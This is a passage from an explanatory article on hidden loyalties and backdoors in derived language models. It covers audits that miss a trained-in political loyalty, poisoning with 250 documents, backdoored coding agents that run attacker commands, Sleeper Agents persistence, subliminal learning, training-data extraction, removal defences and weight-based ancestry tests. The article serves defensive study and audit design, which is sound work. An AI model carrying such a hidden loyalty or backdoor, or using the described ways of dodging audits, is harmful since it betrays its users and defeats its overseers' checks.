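| 7 billion, 6.25% of data | 64.5% | 1.5% | 0% |
| 7 billion, 3.125% of data | 55.5% | 0% | 0% |

The rate in matching conversations was almost the same at all three sizes, although the largest model has 21 times as many weights as the smallest. Each rate comes from 200 conversations, so it could be off by six or seven points. An AI judge labelled the conversations. It agreed with a human on 45 of 50 sampled conversations, and its five mistakes were all false alarms, so the true rates are probably slightly lower.

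The model trained without near misses was much worse at distinguishing the intended politician from others. Its mistakes clustered on politicians who resembled the intended one, which suggests that it had learned a loyalty to a political camp. Banerjee's Kim Jong Un example involved the same kind of spillover, but in this experiment, including near misses in the training data prevented most of it.

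Lamerton and Roger also checked whether the training had changed the models' behaviour in everyday chat. At each point in a text, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the sum of P(v) × log(P(v)/Q(v)) over every possible next token v, where P(v) is the original model's probability for v and Q(v) is the altered model's. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and shifting the odds between two words from 50–50 to 55–45 gives a divergence of about 0.005. For the first four models in the table, it averaged between 0.0019 and 0.0052. A typical user would therefore be unlikely to notice anything, but the average can stay low despite rare but large changes, such as a hidden behaviour.

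This loyalty is fairly simple, because the users already had in mind what would help the politician and the models didn't have to work it out. A model that had only learned to drop its refusals for one politician's most extreme supporters would produce much the same results. So the experiment is good evidence that a model's willingness to help can depend on who benefits, but weak evidence that anyone can train a model to pursue someone's interests on its own initiative.

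Even reaching 70% with the loyalty took a file of about 60,000 conversations, far more training than a backdoor needed. When the researchers trained a backdoor into the 7-billion-weight model for comparison, it worked every time after about 900 examples. At one stage, 21% of other prompts also triggered it, but further training cut this to 1%. *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a demonstration by the security company AISLE, reports a similar difference. A single small fine-tune was enough to put a backdoor into each of five open models, but conditions based on a concept were harder to train than fixed phrases because a model can learn the wrong cue.

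### What auditors could find by asking

Lamerton and Roger then audited the three main models using only black-box access. They repeated the audit at five levels of prior knowledge to see what an auditor would need to know in advance.

| Level | What the auditor knew | Replies that revealed the loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0 of 450 |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0 of 450 |
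| 3 | Also the activating condition | 0 of 450 |
| 4 | The principal, but not the condition | 21 of 450 |
| 5 | Both the principal and the condition | Not counted as detection |

These figures combine five static tests, meaning tests whose prompts the auditors wrote in advance. In the simplest, they asked the model about its loyalties. In two others, they wrote the beginning of a confession, either in the model's answer or in what looked like its private notes, and let the model continue. In the remaining two, the model completed text without the usual chat format or wrote both sides of a conversation. Each test produced 30 replies per model.

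The tests found nothing when the auditors did not know the principal, even if they knew the activating condition. When they knew the politician's name, the success rate rose to just under 5%. The best single result was 5 successes in 30 replies, from direct questions to the 7-billion-weight model.

The zeros don't show that the models were lying, because fine-tuning had taught them how to respond to certain users, and a model can learn that without becoming able to describe it. The standard for success was also strict. A confession had to specify the politician, the condition and the behaviour, while a real auditor might have followed up a vaguer one. The researchers had good reason to be strict, because models often invent hidden objectives in response to leading questions. Across all the models and levels they audited, an AI judge flagged 106 replies as revealing the loyalty, and a human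 reader confirmed only 71 of them.

They also used Petri, an open-source program in which one AI model audits another and adapts its questions to the answers. Petri held 20 conversations with each model at each level. The loyalty never appeared at the first three levels. At level 5, where Petri was told exactly what to look for, it appeared in 40% of conversations with the smallest and largest models and 50% with the middle one. But an unaltered copy of the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations, so an auditor with nothing to compare it to would have taken it for a compromised model.

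Comparing politicians is more informative. In the level 5 static tests on the 7-billion-weight model, the researchers got signs of loyalty 18% of the time for the real principal and 4% to 8% for four others. In principle, an auditor could test every combination from a list of possible principals and conditions and look for one that stands out. With Banerjee's 25 high-priority principals, 40 conditions and 20 conversations for each combination, that would take 20,000 conversations, which a large company could afford. With 2,000 principals and 500 conditions, it would take 20 million. Either search would probably fail if the real condition was missing from the list. Lamerton and Roger consider brute force impractical for even moderately broad lists.

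### Diluting and screening the training data

In the main experiments, about 65% of the training data was poisoned, meaning that the attacker wrote it to install the behaviour. The last three rows of the first table cover versions trained with far more ordinary chat mixed in. The loyalty appeared in more than half of matching conversations even when only about one in thirty-two training examples was poisoned. However, the researchers added ordinary data while keeping the number of exposures to poisoned examples roughly constant. The results therefore show that mixing in ordinary data did not eliminate the loyalty, but they do not show that a few poisoned examples would be enough to install it.

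The diluted versions were even harder to audit. At level 4, the loyalty appeared in 2 of 450 replies to the static tests. In 300 Petri conversations across all five levels, it appeared three times, always at level 5. But a loyalty that rarely appears outside conversations like those in its tests may not appear when an attacker needs it. The researchers think a well-funded attacker with better data could make it more reliable.

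Screening the training data worked better than questioning the finished model. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each mix were, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the 12.5% mix, 5 of the 7 conversations with the top rating were poisoned, compared with 3 of 5 in the 6.25% mix and 1 of 3 in the 3.125% mix. Samples of this size would contain about twelve, six and three poisoned conversations on average, so the top rating probably missed more than half of them, though an investigator needs only one to start asking questions.

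These examples were easy to recognise because they showed an assistant encouraging political violence. A conversation in which an assistant recommends one supplier's surgical gloves looks harmless, and an investigator might see a problem only after comparing thousands of such conversations. Screening also requires the training data, which the hospital doesn't have.

The abstract of *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning concludes that data monitoring and white-box audits are likely to be necessary alongside black-box tests. The study tried no white-box methods, so its low detection rates are little evidence of how well an auditor who can inspect the weights would do. It also covers only one family of fairly small models and one scenario, with a politician as the principal and incitement as the behaviour. A quieter commercial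 preference might be easier to train, because the model would not have to overcome its usual refusals, but these results don't establish that.

### How few documents a backdoor needs

A contractor who does the fine-tuning controls all the data, but other attackers may only be able to slip a few documents into text that a developer collects from the web. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) investigated how many documents such an attacker would need. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in each model's pretraining data.

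The backdoor was very simple and made the model produce gibberish after a fixed phrase. It worked at every model size with 250 documents but not with 100. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model would be choosing between at each step of a text. Output is noticeably worse when perplexity rises by 50, and the phrase raised it by more than 200.

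Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. For the largest model, which trained on 260 billion tokens, that would have been 260 million poisoned tokens. The 250 documents contained only 420,000, or 0.00016% of the total. Training the largest models on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest did not dilute the effect. One likely reason, which Souly and colleagues point out, is that larger models learn from fewer examples. Another is that ordinary documents don't contain the phrase, so training on them probably does little to remove the response.

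In experiments with two other backdoors, the number of poisoned examples again mattered much more than their share of the data. One backdoor made a model with 6.9 billion weights switch from English to German, although further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The other, installed by fine-tuning the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

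These results don't show that 250 documents would install a secret loyalty. All three behaviours were responses to a fixed phrase, and in Lamerton and Roger's comparison a loyalty took tens of thousands of examples, while a fixed backdoor took under a thousand. The studies used different models at different stages of training, so combining their numbers would not give a reliable estimate for a loyalty planted through the web. Souly and colleagues also didn't test models larger than 13 billion weights, which is small by current standards.

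The finding makes spot checks of web data look inadequate. If ordinary documents were as long as the poisoned ones, the 13-billion-weight model's data would contain about 155 million documents. An auditor would have to read around 430,000 of them at random to have an even chance of finding one of the 250 poisoned documents. In practice, the developer would have to screen everything automatically.

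### Coding agents

A backdoor in a coding agent could do much more damage than one that makes a model produce gibberish. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft account of attacks on post-training (the training that follows pretraining), Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and checkpoints can each let an attacker run code on a user's machine.

*Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a related paper with three of the same authors, describes putting backdoors into two open models and running them in three current coding tools. When the trigger appeared in material the agent was working with, the agent issued the attacker's command in up to 96.2% of cases. Depending on the version, the command compromised the confidentiality, integrity or availability of the user's system. The researchers could also make the attack work across different coding tools or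 restrict it to one.

The compromised models kept their ordinary coding ability, and some beat the clean version on standard benchmarks, so a customer comparing them on performance would have had a reason to choose a compromised one. Similarly, good results on routine orders would be no evidence that the contractor had left the hospital's purchasing assistant alone.

Syros and colleagues found that coding agents require a more complex attack than chat models, though they expect this to become less of an obstacle as tools improve. They also say there is no established procedure for certifying that a downloaded checkpoint is free of backdoors. Their attack is a backdoor rather than a loyalty in the broader sense, but a backdoor may be all a principal needs to get into one customer's systems.

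Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant a backdoor without any training by editing the weights of fewer than ten neurons (individual units in the network).

### Access and payoff

Unlike contractors and repackagers, who already have the access they need, outsiders have to break in. Microsoft names compromised accounts, development pipelines and storage systems as possible routes for editing stored weights, according to *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). A company that develops its own models is therefore exposed too.

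Attackers recently gained similar access. In November 2026, two malicious releases of Microsoft's agent-framework, a package for building AI agents, appeared on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. *Microsoft Agent Framework Releases Poisoned With Credential Stealer* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the releases stole login credentials for Microsoft's cloud services and for GitHub's automated build system. This was ordinary malware and involved no altered model.

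That incident makes it more believable that an attacker could get the necessary access, but less believable that they would gain much by using it to alter a model. An attacker who can publish a compromised package can start stealing credentials the same day, without training a model. Altering a model makes more sense when the attacker wants to influence advice, which malware does badly, or when the victim inspects new software carefully but barely checks new models.

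The value of a hidden loyalty also depends on how reliable the behaviour has to be. A supplier would still profit from a preference that appeared in only 70% of large orders. A 70% success rate would be much less attractive to a saboteur who needs the model to act at one particular moment. Someone who publishes an altered model for anyone to download also can't choose who uses it or in what software, whereas the hospital's contractor knows the customer, the task and probably the form in which orders arrive. This makes a targeted change by a supplier or contractor more plausible than the laboratory results alone would suggest, at least where the customer is worth cheating.

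### Use outside laboratories

There is little public evidence that anyone has trained a hidden loyalty into a derived model in practice. Pogorelec reports that Microsoft has not observed attackers using its weight-editing technique, but that statement covers only one method and was released alongside the research that introduced it. People have documented suspicious behaviour in Grok and DeepSeek-R1 without establishing that anyone installed it on purpose.

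How reassuring this is depends on the kind of behaviour. A backdoor that runs commands leaves traces in logs and network traffic, so a company that investigates many break-ins has a reasonable chance of finding one. If such attacks were common, someone would probably have found a case by now. But a purchasing assistant that favours a supplier leaves only a recommendation that looks like any other. If investigators had a 5% chance of noticing each such model, and five were in use, the probability that they had missed all five would be 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

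## What a derived model inherits from its parent

A hospital's purchasing assistant might favour one supplier even if the contractor who built it did honest work, because someone could have trained the preference into the parent model before the contractor downloaded it. Companies often build products on models they didn't make. For example, Cursor's coding model Composer 2 started from Kimi K2.5, an open Chinese model. Whether a hidden behaviour reaches the finished product depends on the behaviour and on how the maker derived the new model from its parent.

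### Why further training can miss a hidden behaviour

If none of the fine-tuning examples contains a backdoor's trigger, fine-tuning doesn't directly train the model to respond differently to that trigger. The backdoor may still weaken as a side effect, because the weights that produce it are also used for other tasks.

Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, put this side effect into a formula. Let L_P measure how badly the backdoor works, so that a lower value means a more reliable backdoor, and let L_FT be the error that fine-tuning reduces. One fine-tuning step of size η changes L_P by roughly

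ΔL_P ≈ −η ∇L_P · ∇L_FT

Here ∇ is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how an error would change if each weight rose slightly. The dot multiplies matching entries in the two lists and adds the results. If the total is positive, the step that improves the ordinary task also strengthens the backdoor. A negative total means the step weakens it, and a total near zero means the step leaves it about the same. Rare trigger words tend to produce totals near zero because a model stores a separate list of numbers for each token, and fine-tuning barely alters the lists for tokens that its data don't contain.

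Kurita and colleagues planted backdoors in BERT, an early language model that many developers fine-tuned to classify text, and then fine-tuned it on clean film reviews. In most of these tests, adding a rare trigger word to a negative review still made the model call it positive every time or nearly every time. When the triggers were the names of five technology companies, the model called every negative sentence containing one of the names positive. Its accuracy on ordinary reviews was still 92%, compared with 92.9% for a clean model.

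Other backdoors weakened. In a spam filter, the most successful attack that left the filter usable worked 58% of the time. Fine-tuning the review model in larger steps and smaller batches cut the simplest attack's success rate from 100% to 39.5% and the most persistent attack's from 100% to 63.1%. The same settings lowered a clean model's accuracy by two percentage points.

### Sleeper Agents and later tests

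The best-known study of persistence is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave one year and exploitable code when it gave the following year. They also trained models to respond to a fixed phrase. They then tried to remove these behaviours with three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gave the models examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning rewarded helpful and harmless answers. In adversarial training, the researchers looked for prompts that provoked bad behaviour and trained the models to respond well to them.

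None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The models behaved much like clean models without the trigger, but their code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities when it was present.

Adversarial training sometimes backfired by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely. They misbehaved less often on prompts that merely resembled the trigger but still responded to the real one. The survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the result as a dangerous false impression of safety. In Lamerton and Roger's experiment, near misses had much the same effect on the loyalty to one politician.

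Hubinger and colleagues installed the backdoors on purpose, so their study doesn't show how often released models contain one. It also tested safety training, whereas makers of derived models often train them heavily for a particular job. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* that this kind of training can damage a backdoor far more than safety training does.

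The researchers started with three Qwen coding models that sent a file of login credentials to an attacker whenever a certain comment appeared in the code. To simulate a developer unaware of this behavior, they fine-tuned each model on 5,000 records of successful programming work. They then applied reinforcement learning on 1,600 tasks, rewarding the model for fixing the problem. The table shows how often the model issued the attacker's command in tests that contained the comment.

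| Model | As supplied | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion weights | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning did nearly all the damage, probably because it taught the models what command to issue in the kind of situation where the backdoor operated. The reinforcement learning tasks were clean, so the rewards would have had little direct effect on the response to the trigger. Each figure is based on 100 tests, so the one-point changes in the last column are too small to be meaningful. In a second set of tests, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning, which could also be chance.

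A rate of 8% is still dangerous if the attacker can keep trying. Someone who placed the trigger in 30 files would have a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts were independent. Zhan and colleagues showed that an attacker can also prepare a backdoor to survive this training. One such backdoor still worked 74% of the time in the 7-billion-weight model after fine-tuning. The figures in the table are for backdoors that were not prepared this way.

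### Adapters, compression and merging

Many people fine-tune with adapters because this takes fewer computing resources, but it also makes them less likely to remove an inherited backdoor by accident. Luong and Chen, in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, report that training an adapter on clean data is notably ineffective at removing backdoors. They argue that the adapter's changes are weak compared with the parent's weights and line up poorly with the directions that matter for the clean task, while still overlapping with those that respond to the trigger. In their view, these problems matter more than the small number of weights in an adapter.

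*Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference* (Li and Kim, 2026) gives figures for some of the other techniques. Li and Kim planted backdoors in two sizes of Llama 2, using five attack methods. Some of the backdoors made the model's answers hostile or otherwise changed their tone, and others made it refuse requests. The table gives the average success rate across the five methods.

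| Backdoor and model size | Untreated | Fine-tuned on 200 clean examples | Pruned | Quantised to 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tone, 7 billion | 28.2% | 30.0% | 13.8% | 16.4% |
| Tone, 13 billion | 52.4% | 52.2% | 44.1% | 42.9% |
| Refusal, 7 billion | 82.0% | 82.7% | 65.8% | 43.6% |
| Refusal, 13 billion | 84.8% | 87.8% | 75.2% | 67.9% |

A short round of fine-tuning on clean data had no useful effect on the backdoors, unlike the much longer training in Zhan and colleagues' study. Pruning and quantisation weakened the backdoors in every test but never came close to removing them. A 4-bit copy therefore carries somewhat less risk from a backdoor in the original model.

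A backdoor's location in a model may affect whether it survives. *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) reported that fine-tuning erased backdoors in a model's later layers but barely weakened those in the first layers. In the larger chat models that Li and Kim studied, the backdoor was spread across many layers, and it still worked after they undid the attacker's changes to the main processing units in any eleven consecutive layers. This redundancy helps explain why moderate damage to the weights often fails to remove a backdoor.

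Merging scales down each parent's changes, and some researchers use this as a defence. Li and Kim mention an existing method that mixes a suspicious model's weights with a clean model's.

A trained-in disposition can also disappear by accident when someone merges an adapter into the parent model. Computers often store weights in a 16-bit format where a weight near 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. If the adapter adds 0.00005 to such a weight, rounding cancels the change. *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026) describes a case in which rounding removed much of what an adapter had taught a model about the welfare of people, nature and AI. The merged model behaved like neither the parent nor the model the researchers had trained. An auditor should therefore test the exact file the customer will run.

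### Subliminal learning

In distillation, a student model learns from its teacher's answers without receiving the teacher's weights. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues found that a student can pick up its teacher's traits even when the answers contain no mention of them. They called this subliminal learning.

In the basic experiment, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal, such as the owl, and then asked it to continue lists of random numbers. They kept only the answers that consisted entirely of properly formatted numbers, fine-tuned a student model on them, and asked the student to name its favourite animal. The student chose the teacher's animal much more often than a control student trained on numbers from a teacher without the instruction. The researchers got similar results with code and written reasoning in place of numbers, and with harmful tendencies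 in place of animal preferences.

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect this when the teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified version goes as follows. Both models start at θ₀, and a little training moves the teacher to θ₀ + a, where the change a gives it the preference. The student then learns to match the teacher's output on some unrelated input. If a is small, the two models' outputs differ by about Ja, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. A step that reduces the squared difference changes the student's weights by

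Δ = η JᵀJa

The dot product of this change with the teacher's is

a · Δ = η‖Ja‖² ≥ 0

The dot product of the student's and teacher's weight changes can't be negative, because it is a squared length multiplied by a positive number. So whatever the input is about, the student's weights never move in a direction opposed to the teacher's change, and they usually move partly in the same direction. If the teacher got its preference from a step that reduced some measure of error, the student's step will also tend to reduce that error.

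This result applies to small changes and doesn't predict how strong the student's preference will become. It also depends on the two models starting with the same weights. If they didn't, their outputs would differ for many reasons unrelated to a, and a step that changed the teacher's preference might do something else in the student. Cloud and colleagues did not find the effect between models with different starting weights, which suggested that shared starting weights might be necessary.

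### How far subliminal learning extends

*Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) reproduced the effect but found that its strength varied. It was strong in Qwen, weaker in Google's Gemma and almost absent in Mistral's Ministral. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. After training on numbers from a Trump-loving teacher, Qwen named Trump in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control student. For some animals the effect reversed, and students trained on numbers from an elephant-loving teacher named elephants less often than the controls did.

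Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, consider subliminal learning fragile. The effect was strongest with medium-sized adapters and vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt. One Qwen student named the wolf in 50.4% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in only 12.9% without one. The rate before training was 8.9%.

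*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) is the most serious challenge to the idea that common descent is necessary for subliminal learning. The researchers used families of small open models whose makers had varied the starting weights and the pretraining data separately. For each setting, they counted the students that came to prefer the teacher's animal more strongly than any control student did. When teacher and student came from the same model, 97% of students passed, and their median gain was 35.3 percentage points. When the starting weights and the order of the data both differed, 19% passed, with a median gain of 0.8 points. Between two families with different architectures, 14% passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

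These shares are far above chance, so the effect doesn't require common descent, although it was usually much stronger with it. Tang and colleagues also got transfer when they trained all the weights of a 160-million-weight model, which contradicts Nief and colleagues' claim that the effect needs an adapter. The results may differ because Nief and colleagues used much larger models that already had chat training. In the 160-million-weight models, strong transfer between different models often took so much training that the students became worse at ordinary language.

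Subliminal learning was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token rather than from its written answers. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. But the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear", even when the text is about something else. When Tang and colleagues excluded animal names from a version of this training that used only the teacher's most likely tokens, almost nothing passed from the model with 160 million weights to one with 410 million.

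### Why filtering the data may not be enough

To distil a model safely, a developer might delete every training example that mentions a suspicious topic. Subliminal learning suggests that this could fail, because examples that pass on a trait can be hard to tell from ordinary ones. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to distinguish number sequences from a model that loved pandas from ordinary sequences. Given one of each, it would have picked the panda-loving model's sequence 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

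*Phantom Transfer* (2026) applied a harder test to ordinary prose. The researchers had a teacher model write short answers with a positive attitude toward a target, such as the United Kingdom. They removed any answer that matched one of about 100 patterns, including words like "Parliament". Another AI model, which had been told about the attack and the target, then rated each answer three times, and the researchers discarded any answer that received a rating above zero. Training on the remaining answers still passed on the preference. Tang and colleagues cite the study as evidence that this can happen even between different model families.

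A student may also acquire a trait slightly different from its teacher's. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that preferences for similar animals, cities or colours often rise together, and that a related trait often increases more than the one the teacher has. An investigator who tested a student only for loyalty to the teacher's favourite supplier could therefore miss a preference for a similar company.

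The risk is greatest when the teacher and student share a parent and the student trains on a lot of the teacher's output. Filtering still helps against openly biased examples, but a developer who distrusts a teacher would do better to use another one, preferably with a different parent.

### When the parent's publisher can recover private data

A hidden behaviour in a parent can also expose the data used to fine-tune it. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, showed that a model's publisher can plant a backdoor and later extract other people's fine-tuning data just by sending prompts to the fine-tuned model. They tested four Qwen and Llama models with between 3 and 32 billion weights. In realistic conditions, they recovered word for word up to 76.3% of the questions in a set of 5,000 training examples, and up to 94.9% when they knew how the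 questions began.

This backdoor survives fine-tuning and reproduces questions from the customer's own training data, not just the ones used to install it. A hospital's questions might include confidential prices or details about patients. The backdoor depends on fine-tuning software that trains the model to predict users' questions as well as the answers, which is the default in several popular tools. Training for longer, adding noise to protect privacy and checking the parent for unusually good recall all failed to stop it without making the model substantially less useful.

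### Removing a hidden behaviour

Someone who knows a backdoor's trigger can train the model to answer normally when the trigger appears, or edit the weights directly, as in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026). Most buyers don't know the trigger, and *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026) notes that existing removal methods usually need the trigger, a clean copy of the model or a lot of computing power.

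Antipov (2026) described three new defences in *Ваш ИИ может быть заминирован* ("Your AI may be booby-trapped"), a November article for the Russian news site SecurityLab. In some tests, they cut the success rate of attacks from nearly 100% to between 0% and 10%. One removes suspicious directions from an adapter without retraining it. Another steers any malicious behaviour into a separate block during training, which the developer can switch off before release. This method would suit a developer with untrusted data, but it wouldn't help a hospital that receives a finished model.

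The remaining method, by Li and Kim, needs neither the trigger nor a clean copy. It assumes that different backdoors use many of the same components to connect a trigger with a response. They make six copies of the suspicious model and train a different known backdoor into each. They train a matching set of copies on clean data alone, then compare the two sets to find the components that the backdoors change strongly and in similar ways. They reset those components in the suspicious model and briefly fine-tune it on 200 clean examples.

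For the tone backdoors, this lowered the average success rate from 28.2% to 2.1% in the smaller Llama model and from 52.4% to 3.2% in the larger one. Refusal backdoors were harder to remove. Their success rate fell from 82.0% to 6.7% in the smaller model and from 84.8% to 26.5% in the larger one. After one of the tone attacks, the repaired smaller model averaged 63.5% on eight general benchmarks, compared with 66.3% for a clean model, and scored 17.6% on a school mathematics test, compared with 23.0%. The backdoored model had scored even lower on both before the repair, so the attack probably caused these losses. The experiments covered only a few fixed kinds of response, and a broad loyalty might not use the same components.

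*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) uses a similar idea, but the defender plants a single known backdoor and then trains it away, hoping to remove the unknown one too. In *LoRA-Patch*, Huo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) correct the directions of an adapter's changes by comparing them with a trusted parent. They report better results than existing defences on five attacks and three models, and their program builds each correction in less than 20 seconds.

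Attempts to switch backdoors off while a model is running have gone less well. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch them off in 16 models by adding a fixed vector to the models' internal activity. A vector based on general questions about the model's intentions worked no better than a random one. One based on the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't normally know the trigger. Even when a treatment stops a backdoor, the behaviour may remain in the weights and become active again later. *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026) investigates this possibility for adapters.

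### Was the behaviour inherited or added?

If the hospital finds that its assistant favours a supplier, it will want to know whether the contractor is responsible. It can first test the parent on the same purchasing decisions. If the parent has the same preference, the assistant probably inherited it. If it doesn't, the preference is more likely to have come from the contractor or the data the contractor used. The hospital should give both models the same system prompt, because in Nief and colleagues' experiments changing the prompt was enough to make a trait disappear.

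Sibling models, which other people made from the same parent, provide more evidence. Suppose a sibling would show an inherited preference half the time, because fine-tuning often erases such preferences, and only 1% of siblings would have the preference for some other reason. Finding it in one sibling would then multiply the odds of inheritance by 0.5/0.01, or 50, while not finding it would multiply them by 0.5/0.99, or about a half. It would take nearly six siblings without the preference to offset one with it.

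A sibling also needs enough tests before it counts as clean. If an inherited behaviour still appears 7% of the time, as in Zhan and colleagues' largest model, there is a 23% chance that 20 tests will miss it and a 3% chance that 50 will.

The siblings should come from makers who used different data, because two contractors who bought the same poisoned dataset could produce the same flaw from a clean parent. Minnich and colleagues treat poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints as separate routes of attack. Siblings are often easy to find. Harabor and colleagues count over 9,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in their names, a label meaning that someone has removed the model's tendency to refuse requests. If several people have done this to the same parent and only one version contains a backdoor, its uploader is the most likely source. The investigator would also need to test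 a merged model's other parents or a distilled model's teacher.

An investigator who can get the contractor's data can repeat the fine-tuning by training a trusted model on that data and the suspicious parent on data known to be clean. If the preference appears only in the trusted model, it came from the contractor's data, and if it appears only in the model trained from the suspicious parent, it came from the parent. If it appears in neither, the contractor may have edited the weights directly or used data they didn't hand over.

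Repeating the fine-tuning on clean data can also reveal a backdoor in a parent model that passes every test in its original form. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) describes a backdoor in image models that becomes active only after fine-tuning. Testing only the original parent would wrongly clear its publisher and cast suspicion on the contractor.

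## Testing for common descent from the weights

To check whether its assistant inherited a preference, the hospital needs to know which model was the parent, and the contractor may have named the wrong one. If the hospital has the assistant's weights, it can compare them with those of likely parents. This works very well for ordinary fine-tunes. Determining which of two related models came first is harder, and comparing weights cannot identify a teacher model if the student's training started from new random weights.

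### Why related models have similar weights

Pretraining starts from random weights, so two developers who train the same design separately start with unrelated weights. Training doesn't bring the two sets closer together, even on the same text, because a huge number of different sets of weights can do the same job. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights and usually changes them only slightly.

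Two independent lists of 4,096 random numbers almost always have a cosine similarity close to 0. If each list is scaled to have length 1, a typical entry is about 1/64 in size, because 4,096 squares of that size add up to 1. The cosine similarity is the sum of the 4,096 products of matching entries. Each product is about 1/4,096 in size and equally likely to be positive or negative, so the products mostly cancel. Their sum has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √4,096 × 1/4,096 = 1/64, or about 0.016. A similarity of 0.9 is about 58 standard deviations above that average.

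Let r be the size of the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights, divided by the size of the parent's weights. If the change points in a direction unrelated to the parent's weights, the similarity between parent and child is 1/√(1 + r²). A change of 10% gives a similarity of 0.995, and even a change half as large as the weights gives 0.89.

However, trained weights are not completely random. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) reports a cosine similarity of 0.089 between Llama 2 and the independently trained OpenLLaMA, and 0.158 between Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. Both scores are low, but 0.158 is ten standard deviations from zero by the calculation above. A tester who relied on that calculation would mistake many unrelated models for relatives, so the test still needs unrelated models as controls.

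### The permutation test

Training a large model repeatedly to get those controls would cost far too much. In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) instead make the controls from one of the two models being tested.

Each layer of a language model contains thousands of hidden units, which each read the layer's input, compute a number and add something to the output. In Llama-style models, this part of the layer computes

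f(x) = D(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ux)

where x is the input, G, U and D are matrices of weights, σ is a fixed curve applied to each number, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. Each hidden unit has one row in G, one row in U and one column in D. If someone moves all three to a new position, the output stays the same, because the order in which the units' contributions are added up makes no difference.

Suppose two developers trained models A and B independently. A's random starting weights had the same distribution at every position, and the training algorithm treated every position alike, so A was just as likely to end up with its hidden units in any other order. B's weights contain no information about which order A got.

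The tester measures the similarity between A and B, then shuffles A's hidden units at random T times and measures the similarity again after each shuffle. If the models are independent, the original similarity is equally likely to take any rank among the T + 1 results. The p-value is therefore

p = (1 + number of shuffles at least as similar as the original) / (T + 1)

If B descends from A, unit 500 in B still resembles unit 500 in A, and every shuffle of the units destroys the match. With 99 shuffles, a related pair should get a p-value of 1/100, the lowest possible.

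This p-value is exact under two assumptions about A. Reordering the hidden units must not affect the distribution of the starting weights, and training from a reordered start must give the same result as training first and reordering afterwards. Standard training methods satisfy both. A developer who gave each unit a different learning rate according to its position would violate the second. Zhu and colleagues give a slightly more general proof to cover dropout, which switches off random units during training.

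Neither assumption has to hold for B, so a developer can test someone else's model without trusting their account of how they made it. The false-positive rate will still be correct, but the test can miss a descendant whose units have been reordered.

Reaching a p-value of one in a million this way would take about a million shuffles. A faster version of the test pairs each hidden unit in A with a similar one in B, choosing the pairs for the best overall match. In related models, most units pair with the unit in the same position. In independent models, every pairing is equally likely, so the rank correlation between the paired positions has a known distribution around zero. The 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2 has 11,008 hidden units in each layer, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.0095, so perfect agreement would be about 105 standard deviations from zero. The test then combines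 the results from all 32 layers into one p-value.

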